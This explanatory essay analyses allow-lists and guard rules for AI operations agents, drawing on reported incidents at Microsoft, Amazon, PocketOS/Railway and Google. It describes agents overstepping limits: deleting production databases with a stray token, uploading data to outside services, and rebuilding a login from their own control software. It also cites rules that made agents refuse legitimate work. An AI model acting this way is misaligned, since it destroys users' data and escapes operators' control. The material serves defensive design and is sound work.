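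In one of those posts, a Microsoft employee who worked with a customer on a web server found that good diagnosis depended less on the model than on the logs and measurements available to it. He advises that a read-only agent should report missing evidence and tell the team what to collect. This is even more important for an agent that can deallocate machines.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

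Microsoft's other approach is to assume that the agent will eventually attempt something wrong, and to set up the environment so that the attempt fails. This doesn't require anyone to judge individual actions.

In one of the four incidents, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. In another, its access token for GitHub, a site that stores program code, had expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Both were sensible ways to finish a task. They were possible because the agent's code ran on the same machine as its controls and had that machine's network access.

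Microsoft has since separated the code that the model writes from the software that enforces policy. The code now runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and the policy software runs outside it. The virtual machine can connect only to approved destinations.

Limiting an agent to approved destinations isn't enough, because it could misuse a stolen credential at a site it legitimately needs. Programs such as `kubectl` therefore receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. When a request leaves the virtual machine, a proxy checks it and replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

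| Incident | What should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|
| Uploading an image to an outside service | The network blocks the destination |
| Rebuilding the login procedure | The control software and real credentials stay outside the virtual machine |
| Copying a customer's secret into memory | A filter removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it (in internal trials) |
| Deallocating a machine without all the checks | A person approves every change, until the guard is ready |

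Because a whole team shares one agent, Microsoft also limits the agent's authority to that of the person asking. An employee who isn't allowed to restart payment cannot get the agent to do it.

These limits work against data leaks, stolen credentials and tampering with the controls. They can be fixed in advance because repairing a system never requires uploading customer data to an unknown website, whatever state the system is in. They still need maintenance. Microsoft found that, after approval, an outside tool server could expand what its tools did, and that the protocol connecting it to the agent could not detect the change.

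Restarting checkout during the sale would pass all these limits. The network allows the connection because the agent needs to reach the cluster. The proxy confirms that the placeholder is for this restart and supplies the credential. The restart then overloads the other replicas. Microsoft acknowledges this gap in its credential and secrecy controls, writing that "neither guarantee prevents an authorized action from being wrong".

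The environment an agent works in can limit the damage from a wrong action. If a shop gives the agent an account that works only in the test environment, the agent's mistakes can't stop real customers from paying. But an agent that repairs production systems needs production access, and harmful restarts use the same access as useful ones.

### Deletions at Amazon and Railway

In December 2025 an outage affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both the newspaper's account and Amazon's response. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.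 A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers contacted it about the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

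The two accounts are largely compatible. An access setting can permit a deletion that an agent then chooses, and the outage would not have happened without both. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. Its reply does not address whether a person would have been as likely to do so, which an operator needs to know before giving an agent that access. The newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is less certain. Amazon called it entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

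The second case is better documented because both companies involved published accounts. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to the founder's version in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working in the test environment when a credential failed to match. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental companies then could not find records for people arriving to collect cars.

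Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's version of events. Railway's interface accepted the deletion because the token was valid, just as it would have accepted one from an automated release script. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those made through the interface the agent used took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

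Railway's change, like Microsoft's boundaries, protects the customer regardless of why somebody requested a deletion. It doesn't prevent the interruption, because the application has no database until somebody restores it. Like STRATUS's undo program, it would also help little with restarts.

Both cases involved deletion, which Microsoft's rule blocks. A list without deletion would have stopped both agents without a load figure or a second model, provided the platform enforced it on every route. The cases therefore support using fixed lists to block operations that an agent should never perform. Amazon's case is less clear than Railway's because deleting and recreating an environment can be a legitimate repair, so an operator might have put it on the list.

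Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a 2025 incident closer to the deallocation, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder. The command failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved a user's files to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them one by one. Creating a folder and moving files are ordinary operations, and the move was harmful only because the folder had not been created. Checking at run time that the folder existed would have prevented the loss. The account is second-hand, and the user has deleted the original post.

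### Google's rules for agents in operations

Google's published design checks the state of the system before an agent changes it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from manual work at L0 to full autonomy at L4. At L2 the agent prepares a repair and a person approves it, while at L3 the agent acts alone in well-defined situations. Google's repair agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Agents need human approval at first and gain more autonomy only after sustained success on incidents that engineers have checked.

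AI Operator cannot run commands directly. It sends each proposal to a separate control layer, Actus, which carries out several checks:

- It does a dry run, which predicts the action's effects without changing anything.
- It confirms that the action relates to an open incident.
- It looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.

If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer. In the shop, a restart could run at once at 03:10 but would have to wait for an engineer during the sale. During a serious outage, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

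Deciding what counts as abnormal is the difficult part. A repair agent acts when something is already wrong, so a sensitive threshold would send nearly every repair to a person, while a loose one would allow restarts during a spreading failure. Google doesn't publish its threshold.

Google also requires that its tools be unable to take down production, whoever calls them. For example, the capacity check before a drain limits the environment, as Microsoft's network and credential boundaries do, but unlike them it uses the state of the system, so it can stop a drain that is authorised but wrong. The equivalent for the shop would be a restart tool that blocks a restart when the remaining replicas lack capacity.

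Papapanagiotou and colleagues give another reason an operation's safety can change after release. When AI tools help developers submit many more changes, rolling a program back to its last good version becomes riskier because the rollback may also remove recent bug fixes and security patches. Google instead switches off the faulty feature or releases a targeted fix. A company that put "roll back" on its agent's list of allowed commands when it released software weekly might need to reconsider that entry if it started releasing hourly.

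The evidence in these reports is uneven. Google compared incidents with and without a tool that suggests likely causes to engineers, and found that the tool cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent. That tool changes nothing in production. AI Operator does, but Google reports only that it has run across thousands of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one successful repair and one failure caused by a wrong diagnosis, but give no rate for either.

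### What incident reports can establish

One credible report is enough to show that a failure is possible. The deallocation proves that an agent with a written procedure and the correct permissions may still act when part of the procedure fails. It says nothing about how often this happens. If N is the number of times agents carry out an operation, p the share that do harm, and q the chance that a harmful case becomes public, the expected number of public reports is

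R = N × p × q

A reader usually knows only R. Microsoft gives part of N in its announcement of the product's general release, where it says that its own services run more than 1,300 of the agents and that these have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. If each incident involved one change, about 1,100 of the changes would have been harmful at the theory section's limit of 3.2 per cent, and three or four at a rate of 0.01 per cent. The single deallocation that Microsoft describes is consistent with both rates, but the shop would allow unattended changes only at the lower one. The incident count also doesn't separate repairs that the agent made alone from those that a person approved.

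The chance that an incident becomes public also depends on the kind of harm. A founder who loses a database writes about it, but a shop whose checkout fails for two minutes may never connect the failure with an agent's restart. Suppose agents cause 10 harmful deletions and 1,000 harmful restarts, and half of the deletions but only one in a thousand restarts become public. The public record would then contain five deletions and one restart. Frequent press reports of deletions are therefore poor evidence that deletions are the main danger.

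Collecting more cases doesn't show how often agents cause damage. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells security products for AI systems, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Those cases could come from thousands of agent actions or from billions.

Nearly everyone who publishes these accounts has something at stake. Microsoft and Amazon sell the agents they describe, and Railway also offers an agent. Crane had contacted lawyers before he wrote his account, and did not yet know that Railway would recover the data. An admission that harms whoever makes it deserves more trust than a claim of success, so Microsoft's account of its failures is more credible than a safety claim based on its count of repaired incidents would be.

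Crane and Abdelwahab are opponents, so the details they agree on are also fairly reliable. They agree on the command, the token's wide access and the lack of any delay. They disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access, which affects who was to blame but not what the agent did. The "confession" in Crane's title is much less reliable. The agent wrote it when Crane asked why it had deleted the data, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its earlier action.

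As with the outage records, only complete logs would provide the missing rates. Google records every AI Operator run and compares the agent's repairs with those that engineers judge correct. It counts a repair as correct only if details such as the program and version match exactly. Google could therefore publish how often the agent chooses the wrong repair, but measuring harm would also require records of the system's state before and after each action.

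## Whether revising the list after an incident is sound

Suppose the shop's agent restarts a checkout replica on a busy Friday evening, and customers' requests fail for several minutes. The software allowed the restart because the builders had put it on the list. They now have to decide whether to change the list. A change may prevent a repeat, but it may also block many good restarts because of a single incident.

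### Five ways to respond

| Response | What the shop would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the operation | The agent can't restart anything | Every good restart needs an engineer |
| Narrow its targets | The agent may restart search and cart but not checkout | Checkout loses its good restarts too |
| Add a guard rule | The agent may restart a replica only if the others can carry the traffic | The rule needs a current load figure |
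| Require approval | An engineer confirms each restart | Delay, especially at night |
| Repair the system | Checkout gets a spare replica, and callers spread out their retries | Money and engineering time |

Repairing the system reduces the harm a restart can do without changing the agent's permissions. It also protects the shop when an engineer or Kubernetes restarts a replica, so the builders should consider it even if they also change the list.

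With a fixed list, the other four responses have to wait for the agent's next release, and the agent can repeat the mistake until then. The builders therefore need an interim control that lets an operator disable a single listed operation immediately. Datadog has one for its restricted shell. Such a control can only remove permissions, so misusing it can't give the agent new ones.

Switching off the agent's restarts causes delays, though. Suppose the agent makes ten restarts a week, the next release is two weeks away, and one restart in 300 does harm. If a harmful restart does 30 times as much harm as a good one does good, the expected harm from the next 20 restarts equals the value of 2 good ones. If engineers make those restarts instead, the delays assumed in the theory section lose the value of about 4 good restarts during the day or 16 at night. On these averages, the shop should leave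 restarts on.

The answer changes if the cause of the incident persists, for example because the sale lasts all weekend. The operator could then disable restarts until the sale ends. Somebody has to be responsible for turning them back on, or the temporary measure becomes permanent without review.

### The case for revision

Builders allow each command based on assumptions about the state the system will be in when the agent runs it. An incident can reveal a state they missed or misjudged. An engineer who causes an outage will probably remember it, but an agent may start its next repair with the same model, instructions and list. Giving the agent a memory of past cases is not a safe substitute for changing the rules, since a remembered case misled Microsoft's agent in the deallocation incident.

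*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, ICML 2026) presents a system that writes new guard rules after incidents. After using a tool, the agent checks the result against a plain-language description of what counts as an incident. If one has occurred, the agent limits the damage, restores what it can and stops the task. It then writes a rule for checking its future plans.

In one example, a coding agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The agent deletes the copy and writes a rule against plans that copy files from system folders into users' folders. Writing a rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent, so an agent can make this kind of revision without waiting for a release.

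Xiao and colleagues ran the same sets of tasks three times. The agents had no guard rules in the first round and added or refined rules as incidents occurred.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household agent | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer-use agent | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

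The code agent needed only nine rules for 54 incidents, so they were more general than a record of each event. But many of the coding tasks within a risk category are very similar, and every round used the same tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the rules prevented known incidents from recurring, but does not test them against new hazards.

Reaching zero incidents also doesn't show that the new rules allow good actions, since an agent that refused every plan would have reached zero too. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks, and the system flagged none of them as an incident. This measures false alarms in detecting incidents, but they do not report how many good actions the new guard rules blocked. The browser test is also weak because the agent completed only 8 of the 35 tasks.

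Another problem for the shop is that the new rules check what the agent plans to do, not the state of its surroundings. After the Friday outage, such a rule might block every plan to restart checkout, including the one at 03:10, unless the agent happened to mention the load in its plan.

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) reduced 461 recorded failures of coding agents to 15 rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent should avoid, any exceptions, and what to do instead. The rules are instructions to the model, and no software enforces them. Dai and Wang tested the rules by giving Claude Code 100 tasks that they hadn't used to write them, running each task three times with the rules and three times without. They also measured unnecessary refusals.

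| Result | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal actions | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs where the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Runs that finished all legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Runs that succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Chance could explain the fall in finished work but not the rise in refusals. On balance the rules helped, since complete successes rose by 13.3 percentage points. Every test task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so the experiment can't show how often the rules would obstruct ordinary work.

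This is the better evidence that rules learned from failures can work on similar new tasks. But each of the 15 rules was based on an average of about 31 failures, and the shop has only one failure to learn from.

### How little one event adds

Suppose the agent had made 300 restarts before the Friday outage, all of them harmless. The 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate p is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only one time in twenty:

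(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.0%

The next restart does harm. The bound is now the rate at which 301 restarts would include no more than one harmful case only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)³⁰¹ + 301p(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.6%

Both bounds are below the 3.2 per cent limit that applies when the loss from a harmful restart is 30 times the benefit of a good one. Before the incident, the record justified restarts as long as this ratio was no more than about 100. Afterwards, the maximum is about 63. The incident therefore changes the decision only if the true ratio is between about 63 and 100.

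Builders can learn much more from one incident about how severe the harm is than about how often it happens. If the outage did as much harm as 200 good restarts do good, the highest acceptable rate of harm falls to about 0.5 per cent, and neither record meets that limit. The builders should therefore update their estimate of the severity before they argue about the rate.

The incident also shows that the average hid a lack of good evidence about restarts at high load. Suppose the running replicas were above 60 per cent load in only 24 of the 300 harmless restarts. For restarts under those conditions, the upper bound was already 12 per cent before the outage, and it is now 18 per cent. The builders had good evidence that restarts were safe in quiet periods, but they applied it to busy periods as well.

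This is a good reason to examine the state in which the harm occurred, but it doesn't show which feature of that state mattered. If the builders look only at restarts of checkout on Fridays between 20:00 and 21:00, they might find one restart and one failure, a harm rate of 100 per cent.

### Many rules fit the same event

The Friday outage was a case of the double restart described in the theory section. Checkout's traffic was 240 per cent of what one replica can handle, and the agent restarted a second of the four replicas before the first was ready. The second restart is the harmful one in the log.

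If the log records ten yes-or-no facts about each restart, such as whether it happened on a Friday, each selection of one or more of those facts gives a condition that fits the harmful restart. That makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 conditions, all of which fit equally well.

The harmless restarts can help to tell the proposed rules apart. The builders apply each rule to every restart in the log and count the good ones it would have blocked. In the invented results below, a rule's net value is 30 for the harm avoided, minus 1 for each good restart blocked. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to a variation on the incident, in which the agent makes the same mistake with search on a Saturday morning at the same load.

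| Proposed rule | Good restarts blocked, out of 300 | Net value | Blocks the same mistake on search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 300 | −270 | Yes |
| No restarts of checkout | 120 | −90 | No |
| No restarts between 18:00 and 22:00 | 66 | −36 | No |
| No restarts on Fridays | 43 | −13 | No |
| No restarts when running replicas are above 60% load | 24 | 6 | Yes |
| No restart until all other replicas of the service are ready | 6 | 24 | Yes |
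| No restart if the remaining replicas would exceed their capacity | 4 | 26 | Yes |
| No restart of checkout replica 2 on Fridays between 20:00 and 21:00 | 0 | 30 | No |

The rule about replica 2 scores best because somebody wrote it to fit the incident exactly, which also makes it almost useless. The Friday rule has the same fault, but it is less obvious.

The capacity rule is the best choice because it is based on a causal mechanism. Two replicas cannot carry traffic that needs 2.4, whatever the day or the service. The builders can reproduce the failure in a test system by repeatedly restarting two replicas under the same load. Even a single incident, which is too little evidence to establish a statistical pattern, can lead the builders to a cause they can test.

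The capacity rule would have blocked four good restarts. If the replica had already hung in each case, it was serving no requests, so restarting it took no capacity away. In that case, the rule should count only the replicas that are serving requests.

Language models make similar errors when they write rules. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the descriptions that AIR uses to recognise incidents. Some were too specific, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which would miss other dangerous objects. Others were too general, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which raises the risk of false alarms. The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

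*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) addresses this problem in the instructions to its rule-writing model, which forbid rules against a command that "merely appeared in the trace". The model must also check whether a proposed rule would match a harmless task and, if so, narrow the rule. Replaying a log checks this by counting the harmless tasks the rule matches, rather than relying on the model's judgment.

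Hindsight makes the choice harder for people too. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a past event had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not. Engineers who review the Friday outage will see a graph of three replicas at 80 per cent and feel that the danger was obvious. The 24 harmless restarts at high load help correct that impression, because similar graphs preceded them.

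### What replaying the log can miss

Replaying the log measures how often the rule blocks good restarts far better than how often it misses harmful ones, because the shop has 300 good restarts and only one harmful one. Catching that one is weak evidence that the rule would catch others, since a rule that catches only 5 per cent of harmful restarts could still have caught it.

Yu and colleagues, whose replay test exposed the faulty payment rule described earlier, point out other limits of the test. When a rule would have refused a call, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a live agent would make a new plan. They also count refusals in runs that ended successfully, but a successful run can still contain a call that should have been refused.

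The results also show why builders should test each combination of rule and operation. The condition behind the faulty payment rule refused none of the 44 calls to resume a customer's line, so deleting the whole rule would have removed a sound restriction along with the faulty one.

Two rules can each pass such tests and still obstruct each other. Suppose one rule forbids restarting a payment replica until the service has spare capacity, and another forbids adding replicas while any payment replica is hung. If a replica hangs during a busy period, the agent can neither restart it nor add another. The builders would find this problem only if they replayed the log against the complete new list and the log contained such a case.

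### How much evidence to require

One way to avoid fitting rules to a single event is to wait for more events. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a new rule takes effect only after enough cases support it. A language model proposes changes to a set of explicit rules, and ordinary software rejects any change that makes two rules contradict each other. The system also scores each proposal on past mistakes and on decisions that the old rules got right.

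If s cases agree with a rule and none disagree, the default requirement is

1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)) ≤ 0.05

The left side is the system's middle estimate of how often the rule is wrong. To pass, the rule needs 13 agreeing cases if none disagree, about 32 if one disagrees, and about 51 if two disagree.

For a rule that refuses restarts, an agreeing case is a harmful restart, so with these settings the shop would have to suffer 13 outages before the rule took effect. That is far too many when outages are costly. Blocking restarts is worthwhile once more than 3.2 per cent of them do harm, so the rule can be worthwhile even if most of the restarts it blocks would have been harmless. Nguyen and colleagues allow different settings for rules that permit and rules that refuse, and the shop would need to use that option.

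Their tests suggest that waiting for evidence mattered less than checking consistency. They scored the rules on a mixed stream of safety and security cases using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Letting every new rule take effect immediately lowered the score by 0.03, while removing the software checks lowered it by 0.13. But the system was normally told the right answer for half of all cases, which is far more feedback than a shop with one outage a year gets.

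*LiSA* (2026) takes a middle course that suits rare incidents better. It applies a lesson locally where the evidence is mixed, and broadly only when more evidence supports it. The shop could first apply the capacity rule to checkout, then extend it to search and cart after testing them.

### Exceptions that accumulate

Even a sensible revision can help make a list too complicated to manage. This has long happened with firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 firewall rule sets from companies and other organisations. They had 144 rules on average, and the largest had 2,671. He looked for 12 errors that break common security guidelines and found nine of them in more than half of the firewalls. The only firewalls with three errors or fewer had very simple rule sets.

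Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 rule sets from two manufacturers and 36 types of error. He measured complexity, C, from the length of the configuration or from the numbers of rules, network objects and connections. The number of errors roughly followed

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(C) − 10

A rule set with a complexity of 1,000 therefore has about 14 types of error, and one with a complexity of 10,000 has about 22.

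The correlation doesn't prove that adding rules makes administrators more careless. Wool counted each type of error only once, and a longer list is more likely to contain each type at least once. The organisations had also asked for an audit, so their firewalls may have been unusually complex or badly configured, as Wool acknowledges. Neither study followed a rule set over time or recorded how many rules came from incidents. The correlation is still a warning to the shop, because one harmful entry can do damage however many good ones the list contains.

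The earlier study provides more direct evidence of the risk from old entries. A new version of one firewall had safer default settings, which could have prevented five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell by only about 2.5, from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool attributes this to the many administrators who had upgraded an existing rule set, which kept its insecure settings. The larger study found no significant difference between software versions.

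Agent rules can accumulate in the same way. When the model in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* proposes new rules, the system automatically keeps the existing ones. The shop's builders have 45 pairs of guard rules to check for conflicts if there are 10 rules, and 780 if there are 40.

A rule can also become unnecessary when the system changes. Suppose the shop adds a fifth checkout replica. At that Friday evening's traffic, two replicas could now be down while the other three ran at 80 per cent. The rule that makes the agent wait for every other replica was useful before, but it would now block a harmless restart while one other replica is down. The capacity rule would allow the restart because it uses the current number of replicas.

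Builders can retire old rules more easily if they know why each one exists. For each rule, *SHE* (2026) stores the reason, the harmful pattern, the harmless cases the rule exempts, and the runs that support it. With this record, the shop's builders could see that the waiting rule came from an evening with four replicas, and test it again when they added the fifth.

### Near misses and blocked repairs

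An incident review starts when customers notice a failure, so it leaves out restarts that almost caused one. Suppose that 8 of the 24 harmless restarts at high load pushed the remaining replicas to between 90 and 100 per cent of capacity, but no requests failed and nobody investigated. Those eight restarts would be better evidence than the Friday outage of how much spare capacity the agent should leave, because the outage went well past the limit. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for a similar reason.

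Reviews also tend to leave out good repairs that the list prevented. If the agent isn't allowed to restart the payment service and the service stays down for ten minutes, reviewers will probably blame the fault that stopped it. The refused restart appears only in the agent's log, although the *STPA Handbook* would count the failure to act as unsafe.

If harmful actions trigger revisions but harmful refusals don't, the list can only become more restrictive. Suppose each review blocks another 10 per cent of the good restarts that the agent can still make. After ten reviews, the agent can make only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the good restarts it could make originally, even though each review followed a real outage and did little harm by itself.

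To correct this, the shop should log every refusal and what happened next. An engineer could judge a sample of the refusals each month. Reviewers would compare those refusals with the harmful restarts before deciding whether to tighten, relax or keep a rule.

### Widening the list after a quiet period

Relaxing a rule because nothing has gone wrong is riskier than tightening one after an incident. Suppose the shop had chosen the rule against restarts above 60 per cent load. Over the next year, the agent makes another 300 restarts without harm, and somebody proposes dropping the rule because it seems unnecessary.

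The quiet year provides no evidence for this, because the rule blocked every restart above 60 per cent. The shop still has only its earlier record of 25 restarts at high load, one of which caused harm. To bring the upper bound down to 3.2 per cent, it would need another 121 such restarts without harm, for a total of 146.

A rule that is too strict soon fills the agent's log with refused restarts that engineers had to make themselves, but a rule that is too loose may cause no visible problem until the next sale. A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year is especially hard to judge, since it may be useless or may protect against a rare state that hasn't recurred.

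The shop can gather the missing evidence safely by requiring approval for restarts at high load instead of refusing them. The agent proposes a restart, an engineer decides whether to allow it, and the log records the system's state and the result. Google grants its repair agents autonomy in a similar way.

A rule that permits something should also require more evidence than one that forbids it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this for cases where wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly refusing it. Replacing 0.5 with 0.05 in their formula raises the required confidence from 50 to 95 per cent and the required number of agreeing cases from 13 to 58. For a permissive rule, these are harmless cases, which are much easier to collect than outages.

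Saved approvals in coding agents are an extreme case because they can widen the list after a single harmless run, when the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the harm rate is still 95 per cent.

### A comparison with pre-approved changes

IT departments have long had to decide which routine changes can skip individual review. Many follow ITIL, published guidance on running IT services. Under ITIL, a standard change is a low-risk, well-understood change that staff may make without asking for approval each time. A normal change must be assessed first, and an emergency change follows a faster procedure.

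An entry on the agent's list resembles a standard change, because people judge the operation once and then allow it many times. This is a fair argument for such a list, since reviewing every routine restart would waste time and make reviewers less attentive.

The comparison doesn't support keeping the list fixed, however. A manager can withdraw approval for a standard change the same day it causes an outage. A shop can also suspend routine changes during its busiest weeks, which is a simple state-dependent guard rule. The person making the change can stop if something looks wrong, even when the written procedure doesn't cover it. The shop's agent has an equivalent to withdrawal only if its builders have provided the interim switch-off.

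### When revision is sound

A permanent revision is sound when the builders can explain how the operation caused the harm and reproduce it in a test. The new rule should then pass three checks:

- It blocks variations of the incident on other days and other services.
- It blocks few enough good restarts in the log to be worth the harm it prevents.
- It doesn't conflict with the other rules or leave the agent without a needed repair.

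The builders should also record the reason for the rule and the assumptions behind it, so that they know to test it again after a change such as an extra replica. If the revision widens the list, the evidence for it has to come from the states it newly permits.

When the builders cannot find the cause of an incident, they should usually require approval for the operation for a limited period instead of removing it. Each approved run adds to the record of how the operation behaves, and removing it would end that record. However, if the operation could do irreparable harm and the agent seldom needs it, they can remove it after one incident without knowing the full cause.

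The Friday outage meets the test for a permanent change. The builders should add the capacity rule, count only replicas that are serving requests, and keep checkout restarts on the list. Until the new release is ready, an engineer can disable restarts before each busy evening and re-enable them afterwards.
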